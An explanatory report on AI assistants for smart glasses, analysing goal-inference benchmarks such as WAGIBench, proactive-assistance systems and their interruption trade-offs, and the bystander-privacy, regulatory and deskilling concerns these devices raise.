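In the second test, the model writes its own answer, as in the taxes example, and the judge scores it. This test matters more because a wearer's glasses will never have four options to choose from. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came first with a mean score of 0.55.

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Multiple choice | Free answers (mean score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | 88% | 0.55 |
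| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 | 88% | 0.50 |
| InternVL2.5 | 78 | 87% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 | 78% | 0.40 |
| InternVL2.5 | 8 | 67% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 | 43% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 | 72% | 0.25 |
| InternVL2.5 | 2 | 44% | 0.21 |

These results cover the full dataset, combining the easier and harder multiple-choice questions. Models sometimes rank differently on the two tests. The smallest Qwen model beat Llama 3.2 by 29 percentage points at multiple choice but did worse when it had to write an answer, so recognizing a sensible goal in a list seems to be a different skill from thinking of one.

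Veerabadran and colleagues describe the top result as producing relevant goals "only 55% of the time". That is not quite what the number means. Since an answer can earn half a point, the mean depends on two shares:

mean score = share of very relevant answers + ½ × share of borderline answers

Very different sets of answers can produce the same mean, as two invented cases show:

| | Case A | Case B |
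|---|---|---|
| Very relevant (1 point) | 55% | 20% |
| Borderline (0.5 points) | 0% | 70% |
| Irrelevant (0 points) | 45% | 10% |
| Mean score | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The assistant in case A is right slightly more often than not and otherwise useless. The one in case B is rarely useless but usually needs correcting. Many people would give up on the first but tolerate the second, especially if they could correct it with one word. With a mean of 0.55, anywhere from 10% to 55% of answers could be very relevant, and anywhere from 55% to 100% could be at least borderline.

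There is also no human score to compare it with, because people answered the multiple-choice questions and graded the models' free answers but didn't write free answers themselves. Many of the scenes are ambiguous, so people might have scored well below 1.

### How reliable the judge is

An AI model scores the free answers, so the scores are only as reliable as its judgments. To test this judge, Veerabadran and colleagues had people watch the videos and rate answers from seven models on the same three-level scale. They then checked whether the judge ranked pairs of answers to the same video in the same order as the people did, counting ties. The judge agreed with people on 76.8% of the pairs. A separate human rater agreed with the others on 75.2%, so the judge was about as good as another person.

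It needed the answer key to do this. Its agreement fell to 63.0% when it had only an AI-written description of the video. Measuring how similar an answer's wording was to the reference goal did even worse, at 59.5%.

This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 was better than the small models. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4.1's score of 0.55 is accurate, because the check compares rankings, not scores. A judge that gave 0.5 to every answer people considered very relevant, and 0 to everything else, would still get most of the rankings right while making every model look much worse. A lenient judge could make them all look better.

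Some individual scores look lenient. In one recording on Stanford AIMS Lab's site, someone takes fish oil as a reminder to take it goes off. Meta's Llama 4 Scout mistook a piece of paper for a lottery ticket and proposed checking whether it had won, but the site lists its score as 1. The samples on the site include no half points, so some of the 1s may be rounded up from 0.5, though even half a point seems generous for this answer.

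The human figure of 75.2% means that people who watched the same video disagreed about a quarter of the time on which of two suggestions was better, or whether they were equally good. An assistant that had learned what the average person wants would still be wrong fairly often about a particular wearer, which is a reason to use that wearer's own history.

### Larger models and more context

Within each family, larger models did better on both tests. The Qwen models' free-answer score rose from 0.25 with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 0.40 with 7 billion and 0.50 with 72 billion.

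Yuan and colleagues write that models of this kind still need more computing power than smart glasses have, so most products send the harder work to data centers. This makes better models available, but it adds delay and requires a connection. A small model on the device would avoid both problems, but the small models did worse in these tests.

Veerabadran and colleagues added one kind of context at a time, testing each on recordings where it was relevant. The gains over vision alone were up to 30% on free answers and 35% on multiple choice.

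Audio helped most in inferring the wearer's goal. In one recording, someone on a basketball court says they have hurt themselves badly. According to the project's website, *WAGIBench*, a model given only the video frames suggested sharing the basketball moment with friends. With the transcript, it suggested finding a chiropractor.

But the transcript also contains the line "I should look for a chiropractor online and make an appointment," and the participant in the taxes example was almost as explicit. The model doesn't have to infer much when the wearer has practically made the request out loud. People alone in a room don't usually announce what they are about to look up, so audio could help less in daily use.

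App data helped less, apparently because the models had trouble finding the relevant entry. Each recording comes with almost 9,000 characters of invented calendar events, messages and searches. When the researchers kept only the useful part, scores rose by up to 12%.

The model sometimes inferred the wrong goal even with calendar data. One wearer's calendar listed a deadline for a University of Washington application, but there was a Christmas tree in the background, and the model suggested searching for decoration ideas. The calendar was invented and gave the date as June 16, whereas real app data would have matched the season.

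**History** also brought smaller gains than audio, and removing the irrelevant episodes improved scores by no more than 5.6%. In one case, a wearer getting ready for bed had played white noise on an earlier night. Given only the frames, the model identified a lamp and suggested searching for modern lamp designs. With the history, it proposed a relaxation exercise, which the judge accepted. In another case, the history showed that the wearer liked music while tidying up, but the model still offered home organization tips.

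The large models coped well with all four kinds of context at once, but the small and medium models were more easily distracted. A company that wanted to run a small model on the glasses might therefore gain more from filtering the context well, for example by passing on only the relevant calendar entry, than from collecting more data about the wearer.

### Were the models "far from practical usefulness"?

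That was the conclusion Veerabadran and colleagues drew in October 2025. The benchmark's limits affect it in both directions.

Real use would be harder in some ways. The models received only the relevant 30 seconds, which reviewers had picked by hand from much longer footage, whereas a pair of glasses would have to find those seconds in a whole day. Every recording also includes a moment when help would be welcome. Most of a day has no such moments, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an assistant stays quiet when it should. The participants were also acting, and someone told to look puzzled by a leaf blower probably makes it more obvious than someone who is actually puzzled.

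The scripts also define what the wearer is supposed to want. In one, the wearer walks toward the front door and looks at several pairs of shoes, and the reference goal is to search for the local weather forecast. Some people would want that, but others would be wondering where they had left their other boots, or would not want anything from their phone. The benchmark can measure how well a model's answers match the scriptwriter's intended goals, which are only a substitute for what a wearer wants.

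About two thirds of the goals are searches. This suits current products, because search is a general-purpose action and a wrong suggestion distracts the wearer only briefly. But the benchmark therefore provides much less evidence about actions such as sending a message, where a mistake could be embarrassing. A model with a mean of 0.55 might be good enough to suggest searches but far from good enough to send messages for the wearer.

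Other limits made the models look worse than they would in a product. Each model gave a single answer, while an app could show three suggestions and let the wearer choose. GPT-4.1 also received frames of only 448 by 448 pixels, about 0.2 megapixels, while most current smart glasses have 12-megapixel cameras, according to Yuan and colleagues. At the lower resolution, handwriting on a to-do list could easily be illegible. On one multiple-choice question about the taxes script, every person chose correctly but only a quarter of the models did. The researchers attributed that failure to perception.

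The conclusion was reasonable for an assistant that acts on its own guesses, but too strong for one that offers a few suggestions and lets the wearer decide. The main reason to doubt it now is that the models are old.

### What newer models can do

Nobody appears to have published WAGIBench results for a model released in 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's eight models are all older, and the highest mean score among them is 0.467, for the large Qwen model. Other tests give some idea of how current models might do on WAGIBench, but they measure different skills.

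The most relevant benchmark is Humanity's Sixth Sense, which the AI company Elorian built with the data company Scale AI. It contains 522 questions about what an image or video implies but doesn't directly show. One asks whether the people around a parked aircraft are visitors or crew. The aircraft's open access panels show that they are crew, but three leading models answered "visitors" on all three attempts. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reported in October that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. On questions about social understanding, which includes people's intentions, the model scored 46.1%, compared with 89.1% for people.

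GPT-6 Astra's 53.6% on Elorian's test isn't comparable with GPT-4.1's 0.55 on WAGIBench. Elorian's test gives credit only to answers that satisfy every point on a list written by people. Its questions also have definite answers, while several suggestions might suit a WAGIBench scene. Comparing the models with people is more useful. In October 2026, the best model was still far behind people at reading intentions from a scene, though it did much better than earlier models such as Claude Opus 5, which scored 22.4% on the same social questions.

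Models do much better at simple perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google benchmark published in November, has 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The researchers built the benchmark from questions that at least one of five models had gotten wrong. Of the 18 models they then tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt.

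The average for those five models fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers in the study, and giving a model longer to reason helped much less with images than with text.

An assistant in glasses depends on this kind of consistency. If it counts the eggs correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, the wearer has to check it every day, which takes most of the effort it was supposed to save. Weaker models were much less consistent, and the lowest score in a comparison of 12 models, including smaller, faster ones, was 18.6%. A company that needs quick answers on a small device may be tempted to use one of these weaker models.

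Two other studies from November differ on how serious the remaining errors are. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 2,876 questions chosen because people find them easy, and found consistent weaknesses in skills such as reading text and tracking objects. *HumanVQA* (2026) had more favorable results. It compared eleven strong models on 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly. Half of the questions were solved by all eleven, and only two were missed by nine or more. The models' mistakes were mostly scattered, so when one model got a question wrong, another could usually answer it.

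GPT-4.1's successors would therefore probably score higher on WAGIBench, particularly on recordings where the older models misread a list or missed a small object. It is hard to say how much higher, because better vision alone would not be enough to work out why someone is looking at their shoes.

### What a small company could add

WAGIBench tests goal inference but doesn't provide a method for it. Carlberg is one of the paper's 13 authors. The paper doesn't describe a working assistant, but it shows what a company would have to improve, and some of those improvements are affordable.

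The most obvious step is to train models for the task. Veerabadran and colleagues tested general-purpose models without doing so. Fung and colleagues write that Meta was also considering models trained to predict a wearer's goals directly from egocentric video. Such a model could do better than its general-purpose equivalent, and might be small enough to run on a phone.

That would require recordings, and Noosphere would probably have to collect its own or reach an agreement with Meta, because Stanford AIMS Lab lists the WAGIBench data under a license that prohibits commercial use. Meta paid participants $50 an hour. At that rate, 264 hours of footage would cost $13,200, or $66,000 if each recorded hour took five hours of paid work. Recruitment, review and equipment would add to that, but a company with about $10 million could afford several datasets of that size.

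It could also record where the wearer is looking, which WAGIBench left out. Yuan and colleagues describe GazePointAR, a system that combines gaze, pointing and earlier conversation to work out what a person means by "this". With gaze data, the model might have detected that the wearer with the application deadline wasn't looking at the Christmas tree.

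## Proactive assistance: when to help, and with whose data

In WAGIBench, the wearer has already called on the assistant. Proactive assistance, or help that the wearer hasn't asked for, requires the assistant to choose when to act. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that this would need a new dataset, with more examples of moments when the assistant should do nothing. A baker holding an empty flour bag might welcome an offer to add flour to the shopping list, but would find it a nuisance while on the phone or after adding flour to the list a minute ago.

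### A rule for interrupting

Suppose the assistant can estimate p, the probability that a message would be useful to the wearer right now. A useful message is worth B and a needless interruption costs C, both compared with saying nothing. The expected value of speaking is:

expected value = p × B − (1 − p) × C

The assistant should speak only if this is greater than zero, which is the case when:

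p > C ÷ (B + C)

If useful help is worth 1 and a needless interruption is worth −3, the threshold for sending a message is 3 ÷ 4, or a 75% chance that it will help. An assistant that puts the chance at 60% should keep quiet, even though the message would probably help.

The threshold falls when the stakes are high. If a warning about a pan catching fire is worth 27 instead of 1, the assistant should speak once it is more than 10% sure. Interrupting someone also does far more harm when they are carrying a pot of hot oil than when they are waiting for a kettle to boil. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, applied this kind of reasoning to office software in 1999, but glasses worn all day have to distinguish far more situations than a desktop program does.

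### Rare moments and false alarms

Even a fairly accurate assistant will interrupt too often if the wearer rarely needs help. Suppose the assistant could speak at 1,000 moments in a day, and the wearer would welcome help at 20 of them. The assistant detects 90% of those 20, but it also speaks up at 5% of the other 980.

| | Help welcome | Help not welcome |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant speaks | 18 | 49 |
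| Assistant stays silent | 2 | 931 |

The wearer gets 67 interruptions, about one every 14 minutes over a 16-hour day, and 27% of them are useful. With the values above, the assistant's net value for the day is 18 × 1 − 49 × 3 = −129, so the wearer would be better off not wearing the glasses. To break even while still catching 18 moments, the assistant could make at most six needless interruptions, which would require its false alarm rate to fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

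Researchers describe this trade-off using precision, the share of the assistant's messages that are right (27% here), and recall, the share of the moments needing help that it catches (90%). They often combine the two into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high and is 41% in this example. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so it overrates an assistant that interrupts often if needless interruptions do more harm than useful help does good.

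### Vinci2: offering help in everyday video

*Vinci2* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a proactive assistant and a test for it. The test, EgoServe, has about 3,400 occasions for help in roughly 128 hours of first-person video. Some of the footage follows three people through five days of ordinary life, and the rest shows people cooking or doing practical tasks with an instructor. The help ranges from safety alerts, which need only the current scene, to coaching about habits that become visible over several days.

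The assistant's software, EgoMemo, turns each short clip into a written description, then summarizes the descriptions over longer periods, up to an hour at a time for the multi-day recordings. It also keeps an archive of images and a map of how people, objects and events relate to one another. At each step, a language model processes the latest description, searches these memories if necessary, and either writes a message or sends nothing.

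A message counted as correct only if it offered the right type of help close to the right time, with a margin of 60 seconds for the everyday recordings and 10 to 25 seconds for the others. EgoMemo's overall F1 was 8.0%, compared with 4.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini without the memory system. EgoMemo also used GPT-5-mini to make decisions, so most of the gain probably came from the memory. EgoMemo did best at suggesting the next step in a task, where it scored 24.7%. On linking the current situation to an earlier day, it scored 4.9% and GPT-5-mini scored zero.

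These scores are very low. With equal precision and recall, an F1 of 8% would mean only about one message in twelve was right. The content was mediocre too, since an AI judge gave the correctly timed messages an average of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5.

But the score may not reflect what wearers would have thought of the messages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the list of occasions for help from existing descriptions of the videos, and people then checked it. The wearers never said when they wanted help, so a welcome suggestion that wasn't on the list counted as a false alarm. The list may also include unwelcome suggestions. In one example that Gong and colleagues present as a success, EgoMemo issues a safety alert because someone is scrubbing a knife with bare hands. Many people wash knives that way every day and would find the alert irritating.

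EgoServe also has about 27 occasions for help per hour, compared with just over one per hour in the invented day above. An assistant with the same false-alarm rate would have much lower precision when help is rarely needed.

### Pro²Assist: guidance through a task

Pro²Assist avoids much of this difficulty by having the wearer ask for guidance once, at the start. Someone might say that they are going to make tea and want step-by-step instructions. The system then decides when to give each one. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pro²Assist*, ran it on a pair of smart glasses connected to a server:

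1. The system finds a guide to the task on the website WikiHow, and a language model turns it into a list of steps.
2. A motion sensor in the glasses tracks the wearer's head. The camera normally takes a pair of frames every second, and every half second when the head moves quickly, because people often turn their heads when they move on to a new step.
3. Software discards frames in which little is moving, paying particular attention to the hands.
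4. A vision-language model identifies the current step and how far along it is, then decides whether to speak.
5. A final check withholds the message if the step and its progress haven't changed since the last prediction.

That last check cut perceived intrusiveness by more than half. It also lets the system recover from mistakes, because it marks a step as finished only after several recent predictions agree that the wearer has moved on.

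On annotated frames from ten tasks, including making coffee and putting up a tent, Pro²Assist was right about whether to speak 86.9% of the time. The other 13.1% were split between missed help and needless messages, each below 8% of the total, so needless messages made up at least 5%. That rate is tolerable during five minutes of cooking, but over a day of 1,000 moments it would mean at least 50 needless interruptions.

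Xu and colleagues also scored how early each message came within the period when it would be useful:

timing score = e^(−(time of message − start of period) ÷ length of period)

A message at the start scores 1, one halfway through scores 0.61 and one at the last moment scores 0.37. A missed message, or one about the wrong step, scores zero. In tests with 20 people making tea, sandwiches and other simple food, Pro²Assist scored up to 2.29 times as high as the systems Xu and colleagues compared it with. One of those systems, VideoLLM-online, which is designed to respond to live video but has no guide to the task, averaged 0.33. On three dishes not in its training data, Pro²Assist still averaged 0.67.

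This is better evidence about timing than EgoServe provides, because the participants saw the messages while they worked, and they watched their own recordings and marked when they had needed help. Eighteen of the 20 found the system useful and 11 found it minimally intrusive, while four thought the help was somewhat long or excessive. Most of those four had done the task before. One experienced participant complained of having to wait for an instruction on a short, simple step. Another participant was still scooping peanut butter when the glasses announced that the step was done.

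The same message can therefore be worth more to a beginner than to an expert, and an assistant would need some idea of the wearer's skill to set B and C sensibly. But each recording lasted only about five and a half minutes, and everyone knew they were testing an assistant. The study can't show whether people would still welcome the messages after a month, or whether the system could detect on its own that someone making tea wanted no help.

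### ProactEgoMem: remembering for the wearer

An assistant can also be proactive without saying much, by noting things the wearer may want to know later. *ProactEgoMem* (Liao, Kokowski et al., 2026) tested this with 300 clips of daily life and 100 from laboratories. The models had to save briefly visible information such as a label, track whether things like faucets were on or off, and remember where objects had moved. In the easier version, the model only had to send a message at the right moment. In the harder one, it had to start a recording or tracking tool, keep it running and stop it when the event ended.

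Each of the thirteen models tested received one request per second of video, with the ten most recent frames. The best F1 for messages was 19.0%, which Qwen3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored on tracking the state of objects. About one in seven of its messages was right, and it caught about a quarter of the events. Inkling-Small, the model with the highest recall, caught 79.5% of the moments when there was information to save, but only 1.9% of its messages were right, so the wearer would have received about 50 useless messages for every useful one. The highest precision any model reached on messages in the everyday clips was 29.6%, far below the 75% threshold in the earlier example.

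The models were much better at describing events than at detecting them. When a model detected an event in the harder version, its closing message identified the right object and outcome 87.8% of the time on average. Models also tended to start late, typically by 1 to 3.5 seconds in that version. A short delay hardly matters for a running faucet, but it may be too long when a shopper looks at a price tag for only a second.

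Liao and colleagues also tested whether the saved frames were useful. After each clip, a model answered questions using the frames the assistant had chosen to keep. These worked better than frames taken at regular intervals for questions about written information, but only about half the time for questions about object states and locations. In nearly every case, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points higher when the model received the correct part of the video, so choosing what to keep was a large part of the problem.

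The low scores are partly due to the models Liao and colleagues chose, which were mostly small or medium-sized. A larger model might do better, but one request per second adds up to 57,600 in a 16-hour day, so a company would have a strong reason to use a cheap one. The clips were also unusually eventful. The everyday ones average about 78 events per hour because the researchers selected footage in which a memory would be useful. And since the wearers recorded the footage for other purposes, nobody could say which events they would have wanted an assistant to remember.

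### Recording other people

An assistant that responds only to requests can leave its camera off until it gets one. With Meta's current glasses, for example, the wearer can activate the assistant by saying "Hey Meta." PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* reports that, in the regulator's tests, the phrase worked almost exclusively when the wearer said it, and accidental activations were rare. A proactive assistant can't notice a running faucet or a forgotten bag unless it is already watching, so it also observes the wearer's family, colleagues and fellow passengers.

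Microphones extend the problem to people out of view. The EDPB, which brings together the European Union's privacy regulators, warns in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that advanced microphones can pick up background conversations that the wearer isn't part of. It adds that people may behave less freely if they think someone might be recording them.

The WAGIBench team avoided most of these problems. The participants in its scripted recordings agreed to have the data released publicly and removed personal details from the scene before recording. No other participants were in the background. The researchers blurred faces and license plates, and at least three people reviewed each video, rejecting any that might still identify someone. An AI model made up the calendars and messages, so they didn't expose anyone's private life.

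A commercial assistant can't copy these measures. Its wearer will pass many people who haven't agreed to be recorded, and it needs the wearer's real calendar to help with appointments. Human review would also create a privacy problem, because strangers would watch footage from inside people's homes. The G7 DPAs (2026), the data protection authorities of seven large economies, noted a growing number of reports that content reviewers may see extremely intimate footage from smart glasses.

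In the EU, the company behind the assistant can't leave these problems entirely to the wearer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, exempts a wearer's purely personal activities, such as sending a video to a friend, but this exemption doesn't cover the businesses that supply the technology. According to the EDPB, a company may be legally responsible for the data when its AI answers a wearer's question by analyzing a camera image that includes other people. If so, it must meet its own duty to inform those people and should not rely on the wearer to do so. This could apply to a startup whose app runs on another company's glasses, if it offered the app in Europe.

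### Safeguards and their costs

If the glasses process video themselves and delete it immediately, the company's staff can't watch it and hackers have no large collection to steal. But the small models that fit on such devices did much worse on WAGIBench than the largest models, and they can also be slow. Pro²Assist took 0.49 seconds to produce an answer on a powerful desktop graphics processor and 4.51 seconds on a Jetson Orin, a compact computer for robots and similar devices. About a third of the participants wanted help within one second.

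Battery life is another obstacle. Yuan and colleagues point out that most smart glasses have batteries of 200 to 300 milliamp-hours, less than a twentieth of a typical phone's capacity. Pro²Assist's glasses used 2.2 watts on average, even though a server ran the AI model. At a typical battery voltage of 3.8 volts, the glasses' 245 milliamp-hour battery holds about 0.93 watt-hours, enough for roughly 25 minutes at that rate. Xu and colleagues say the battery supports up to five hours of continuous operation, presumably under a lighter load.

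Processing the video on a phone in the wearer's pocket could be a reasonable compromise, since a phone has a bigger battery than the glasses and the video would stay with the wearer. But even if the video never reaches a company's server, bystanders still haven't consented to the glasses analyzing them.

Companies can also limit what the assistant keeps:

- **Text instead of video.** EgoMemo's written descriptions could replace most of the footage, but they lose fine visual detail. They can also be as revealing as a picture, for instance if one records that a colleague was crying.
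- **Blurred faces.** Blurring makes strangers harder to identify in stored images. It doesn't disguise their voices, and the assistant could no longer remind the wearer who someone is.
- **Fewer frames.** A motion filter like Pro²Assist's reduces how many images reach the AI model. The camera still has to take them, so the people in front of it would notice no difference.
- **Restricted places.** The wearer, or the venue, can switch the assistant off in changing rooms, schools and clinics. This protects people where a recording would do the most harm, but a blind wearer who depends on spoken descriptions may need help there too.

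### The Dutch case against Meta's glasses

The most familiar safeguard is a small light that shows when the glasses are recording, and a Dutch court case may soon test whether it is enough. On November 26, 2026, the consumers' association Consumentenbond and two foundations, Offlimits and The Firewall, asked an Amsterdam court to ban sales of Meta's camera glasses in the Netherlands. They argue that the glasses make it too easy to film people secretly (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming*).

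The groups also want changes to glasses people already own and a ban on training Meta's AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. In *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, Soares (2026) expected a ruling by December 24. A week before the hearing, the Dutch privacy regulator had examined six models of AI camera glasses and advised consumers not to buy any for general use for now. The Firewall's *Weg met die vunzige 'gluurbril' van Meta*, a plaintiff's account of the case, accuses Meta of sending images and sound straight to its cloud without explaining exactly how it will train AI on them.

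The evidence against the light is fairly strong. Soares reports that HateAid, a German campaign group, found that 61% of adults did not correctly recognize it as a recording signal. HateAid has an interest in that result because it has filed a criminal complaint over the glasses, but the Hamburg regulator also found that the light is not a reliable way to inform bystanders and that its visibility depends heavily on distance, angle and surrounding brightness. TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit* found that Meta has at least closed one loophole, and wearers can no longer get around the signal by covering the light.

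The dispute is mainly about people who choose to take a photo or video. A proactive assistant would make the light even less useful, because the light would be on all day. Passersby could tell that the glasses were active, but not whether they were saving their conversation or checking for a running faucet.

EU governments are meanwhile backing changes that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. Their proposal would explicitly recognize a company's "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training. It would also drop an unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed, so a company could sometimes keep using a person's data despite their objection. In Europe, a startup could therefore find it easier to train on footage from glasses but harder to sell a product that records it.

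UODO, Poland's privacy regulator, cites a January 2026 survey by its French counterpart in which 67% of respondents considered smart glasses a threat to privacy.

### The wearer's own judgment

Even an accurate, discreet and legal assistant could leave its wearer worse off by doing too much of their thinking. A cook who always hears the next step has little reason to learn the recipe. Someone who relies on the glasses to find a hammer may stop noticing where they put it. The wearer then has less knowledge to fall back on when the assistant is wrong or its battery runs out.

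False memories are especially serious. *From Seeing to Acting* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026) points out that a person can retry after a wrong answer, whereas a false memory can affect them long afterward. Wearers are also unlikely to notice the mistake if they asked the glasses to remember something so that they wouldn't have to pay attention to it.

In Pro²Assist's user study, participants could usually carry on when the system misidentified a step because they knew where they were in the task. One was reaching for cinnamon when the system mistook the target for the banana slices next to it, and it corrected itself once they had picked up the cinnamon. This gives some support to the worry, because people who had stopped following the task would have been easier to mislead. But Xu and colleagues attribute that awareness partly to the system's earlier, correct instructions, so guidance may also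 help people keep track. A better test would have people learn a task with or without the glasses, then repeat it weeks later without them.

The usual reply is that wearers can decide how much help they get. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) lists proactive assistance under human control as a research direction. A simple setting could let the wearer choose C in the interruption rule. With useful help worth 1, setting C to 1 would allow a message whenever the assistant's confidence was above 50%, and setting it to 9 would raise that threshold to 90%. The wearer could also allow only safety warnings, or ask for one-word reminders instead of full instructions, which would have suited the experienced participants in Xu and colleagues' study.

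This works well against annoyance, which people notice immediately and can fix, but less well against the loss of skill, which happens gradually, and the people who depend most on the assistant have the most reason to turn it up. A company could reduce the risk by making the assistant offer less help as the wearer improves, or by having it ask "What comes next?" before giving the answer. Whether that is desirable depends on the person. An apprentice electrician needs to learn the job, while someone with memory loss may just want to know whether they have taken their pills.

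Bystanders have no such setting. Even if a wearer limits messages to one a day, the camera may still run all day to find the right moment to send it.
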